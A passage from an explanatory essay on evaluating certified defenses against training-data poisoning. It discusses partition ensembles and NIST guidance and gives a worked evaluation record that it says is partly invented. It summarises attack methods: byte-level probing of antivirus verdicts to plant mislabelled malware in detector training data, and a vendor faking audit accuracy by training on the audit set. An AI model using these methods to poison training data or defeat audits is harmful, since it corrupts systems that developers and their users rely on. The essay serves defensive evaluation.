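Someone can accept most of these objections and still favor certificates, because a valid proof permanently rules out every attack within its scope. Cullen and colleagues themselves acknowledge that an attacker can defeat other defenses by finding just one route that the defender overlooked.

Recent tests of uncertified poisoning defenses support this. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026) attacked models that predict numbers. The attacker knew the training data and the model but not the defense. The attack still got past existing defenses, and in some cases the defended model did worse than an unprotected one. *Phantom Transfer* reports that its attack survived 11 defenses that work on the data, including one in which another model paraphrased every example. But its datasets were fully poisoned, and a certificate that assumes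 a small number of poisons wouldn't cover them either, so the result is more a reason to distrust filters than to trust certificates.

Cullen and colleagues agree that partial protection is still protection, but they expect the word "guarantee" to mislead people. Their objection is to how developers describe certificates, so a developer can meet much of it by stating the scope precisely. Sosnin and colleagues, for example, set out the assumptions behind their exact certificates and what each assumption implies.

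### When a certificate raises the attacker's costs

Another argument for certificates is that they force attackers to use harder methods. This is true only if the certificate blocks the easiest method and the remaining ones are harder.

Suppose three poisoned images can change a prediction in an undefended model, and a certified defense guarantees that an attacker needs at least ten. If each poisoned image requires a verified account that costs the attacker $50, the price of an attack rises from $150 to at least $500. If the developer scrapes the web and a $10 domain can supply thousands of images, the price is $10 with or without the defense.

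Real attackers seem to prefer methods that take little effort. NIST describes a study of a commercial phishing-page detector in which researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples the detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had used simple tricks such as cropping and blurring, and none of the optimization methods common in research.

An attack that a certificate doesn't cover can take little effort, as attacks on malware labels show. Many developers of malware detectors take their labels from the verdicts of antivirus programs, often through VirusTotal. In *Weaponizing Ground Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) exploit a difference between the two kinds of program: an antivirus verdict may depend on a few particular bytes, while a machine-learning detector uses broader patterns in the file. Their software overwrites part of a malicious file, checks whether the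 verdict changes, and narrows the search until it finds a byte that affects the verdict. Changing such bytes makes the antivirus program classify the file as harmless, although the detector's input stays almost the same. The attacker then submits several variants and waits for developers to collect them with their wrong labels.

Poisoning 0.06% of the training data for each target file made the detectors misclassify 92% of the targets on average, while their performance on other files barely changed. Yang and colleagues tested six defenses, and even against the best one the attack succeeded 82% of the time on average. One of the six was DPA with only five partitions, which can never certify more than two changes. In a dataset of 50,000 files, 0.06% is 30 files, so even a 50-model ensemble with its maximum radius of 25 would offer no guarantee. The attack therefore doesn't contradict the theorem,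 but it can exceed the theorem's limit with little effort, because ordinary users can submit files to VirusTotal.

Yang and colleagues ran the training experiments on a simulated service with 13 antivirus programs. On VirusTotal itself, they got harmless files labeled malicious under the thresholds that developers commonly use. When they disguised malware, fewer programs flagged it, which they call a potential risk.

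### Valid proofs of the wrong property

Cryptographic audits of models have a similar gap between what a proof establishes and what people want to know. The company first makes a cryptographic commitment to its model, which prevents it from swapping models later. It then proves, without revealing the model, that the model meets a standard, such as 95% accuracy on a set of audit data.

Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026), in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, show how a company can cheat if it sees the audit data before it commits to a model. It trains on the audit examples with their correct labels and surrounds each one with near-copies that have wrong labels. In one case the resulting model scored over 99% in the audit and below 30% on fresh data from the same source. Of nine published schemes, six were at least partly vulnerable. Luck and colleagues stress that the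 earlier proofs are technically correct. The proofs establish accuracy on one dataset, but customers care about accuracy on their own cases.

The attacker in these audits is the company that provides the model. It can choose all the training data and set the model's weights directly, so a limit on the number of poisons does not constrain it. It could also skip a defense it had promised to run. In data poisoning, the company is the defender and an outsider controls part of the data, so the cheating attack is not evidence against DPA.

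Their solution still helps an evaluator when the vendor of a certified ensemble wants it to score well. The vendor should commit to the finished models before the evaluator draws the test data. Luck and colleagues calculate that with 10,000 fresh examples, measured accuracy will be within 2 percentage points of true accuracy more than 99.9% of the time. The same calculation works for certified accuracy, since each test image either counts as correct and certified or does not.

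### What official guidance says

NIST's 2025 taxonomy names DPA, its variant with overlapping partitions, BagFlip and FCert as certified defenses against poisoning. NIST calls the results of such methods "encouraging" but says more research is needed to extend them to more complex models and more types of data, and to improve their performance. It also describes applying them to very large models, such as language models, as a challenge.

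NIST's taxonomy does not specify how large a certified radius is enough. It deliberately does not cover how organizations should decide whether to use a system, given the known attacks and defenses, and NIST describes its guidelines as voluntary. NIST does recommend measuring robustness and accuracy together, because a defense can improve one while reducing the other. It also notes that formal verification is costly, so other fields use it mainly where regulations require it.

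In November 2026 NIST released a draft successor, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2026), and invited comments until December 18. NIST says the draft focuses on attacks on agentic systems, which act on a user's behalf. In June, NIST announced a mathematical proof that it says supports continuous monitoring and updating of AI systems. For a certified ensemble, this would mean recomputing the radii and repeating the checks whenever the data, code or models change.

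### Writing the verdict

An evaluator can fit the findings on one page, as in the record below for the 50-model ensemble. In this example, the images come from public uploads, with at most three per verified account. The accuracy figures come from published experiments, but the upload rule, the checks and the attack results are invented.

| Item | Finding |
|---|---|
| Distance | Number of images inserted or deleted. Editing an image counts as two changes. Changing only a label affects one vote, because the hash ignores labels. |
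| Counting unit | One image. With the limit of three per account, a radius of 9 covers new uploads from three malicious accounts. |
| Shared computations | None found. Each model uses its own normalization constants and random seed. Adding one image changed one model in each of five tests. |
| Trusted components | Training code, software libraries, hardware and the account check. The developer chose the settings before collecting data and used no pretrained model. |
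| Covered predictions | Correct and certified: 58% of test images at five changes, about 50% at nine, 46% at ten. |
| Test data | The public CIFAR-10 test set, which the developer could see before training. |
| Attacks inside the radius | Five insertions changed none of the 7,268 predictions with a radius of at least 5. |
| Attacks outside the radius | The image with 31 votes against 12 changed after 27 insertions. The true minimum is between 10 and 27. |
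| Accuracy cost | 70% without an attack, compared with about 95% for a different, undefended network trained on all the data. |
| Not covered | Triggers added to test images, compromised training code, and attackers with more than three accounts. |

The row on test data is a weakness, and the evaluator should say so or repeat the measurement on new photos. The record should also identify the exact versions of the data, code and models, so that nobody applies it to a later version.

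Many readers will see only one sentence of the evaluation. This one claims too much:

> The classifier is certified robust against data poisoning.

It suggests that every prediction is safe from every poisoning attack, when half the test images are either misclassified or have a radius below 9. A more accurate sentence is longer:

> For about half of the test images, the ensemble gives the correct answer and no three accounts could change that answer by uploading photos. That protection assumes that the three-photo limit holds, the training software is sound and nobody alters the test image.

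A reader can check each of these conditions. For example, a reader who knows that accounts sell for 50 cents can see that the guarantee is weak.

### Whether to deploy, repair or reject the defense

The evaluator can begin with the maximum radius, since checking it requires no training. If a plausible attacker can make 26 changes, a 50-model ensemble guarantees none of its predictions against that attacker. The developer should reject the defense unless a larger counting unit, a limit per contributor or more partitions would solve the problem without unacceptable drawbacks. For an open web scrape, there may be no such solution.

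If the evaluator finds a fixable flaw, such as pooled normalization or a missing upload limit, the developer should repair it and the evaluator should recompute the radii. Hashing by account instead of by image changes every partition, so the old votes and accuracy no longer apply.

Deploying a certified defense makes sense when the important predictions have radii larger than a plausible attacker's budget, the assumptions have passed their checks, and the users can accept the lower accuracy. Suppose 50 hospitals each train a model on their own records, and the models vote. An attacker can't easily add a fake hospital, and would have to corrupt at least ten real ones to change a vote of 31 to 12, so a radius of 9 is strong protection here.

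The image ensemble's 25-point loss of accuracy is probably too large for everyday use. The developer could use the more accurate network for routine predictions and consult the ensemble only on the few that are worth attacking, with a person deciding whenever the two disagree. Fooling only the accurate network would then lead to a review instead of a wrong answer. But models with accuracies of 95% and 70% must disagree on at least a quarter of images, so this works only for a small number of decisions.

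### Spending the effort on data provenance instead

Provenance is a record of where each training example came from, who supplied it and whether anyone has changed it since. NIST recommends such records, along with access controls and checks on the data, for targeted poisoning. Provenance does not lower accuracy unless the developer discards data because of it. After an attack, investigators who have traced a wrong prediction to a poisoned example can use the records to find everything else the same person supplied.

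However, provenance does not limit what a contributor with permission to upload can do. It would not have stopped the attack on malware labels, because the records would correctly show that each file and its label came from VirusTotal and that nobody had changed them since, but the labels would still be wrong. A certificate covers such files as long as there are few enough of them.

Knowing who supplied each image can make a certificate stronger, because the developer can then hash by contributor. Luck and colleagues suggest that each person could sign their own record with a cryptographic key, to stop a dishonest company from copying records. They leave an efficient version of this to future work. The same signatures could identify contributors for the hash, if someone checks that each key belongs to a different person.

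A developer with a limited budget should usually start by tracing where the training images came from, because the results show whether a certificate is worthwhile. If only 200 of the 50,000 images came from strangers, the developer can delete them and train one accurate network on the other 49,800. If 40,000 came from strangers, deleting them would leave too little data, and an ensemble that counts poisons by contributor would be a much better option.
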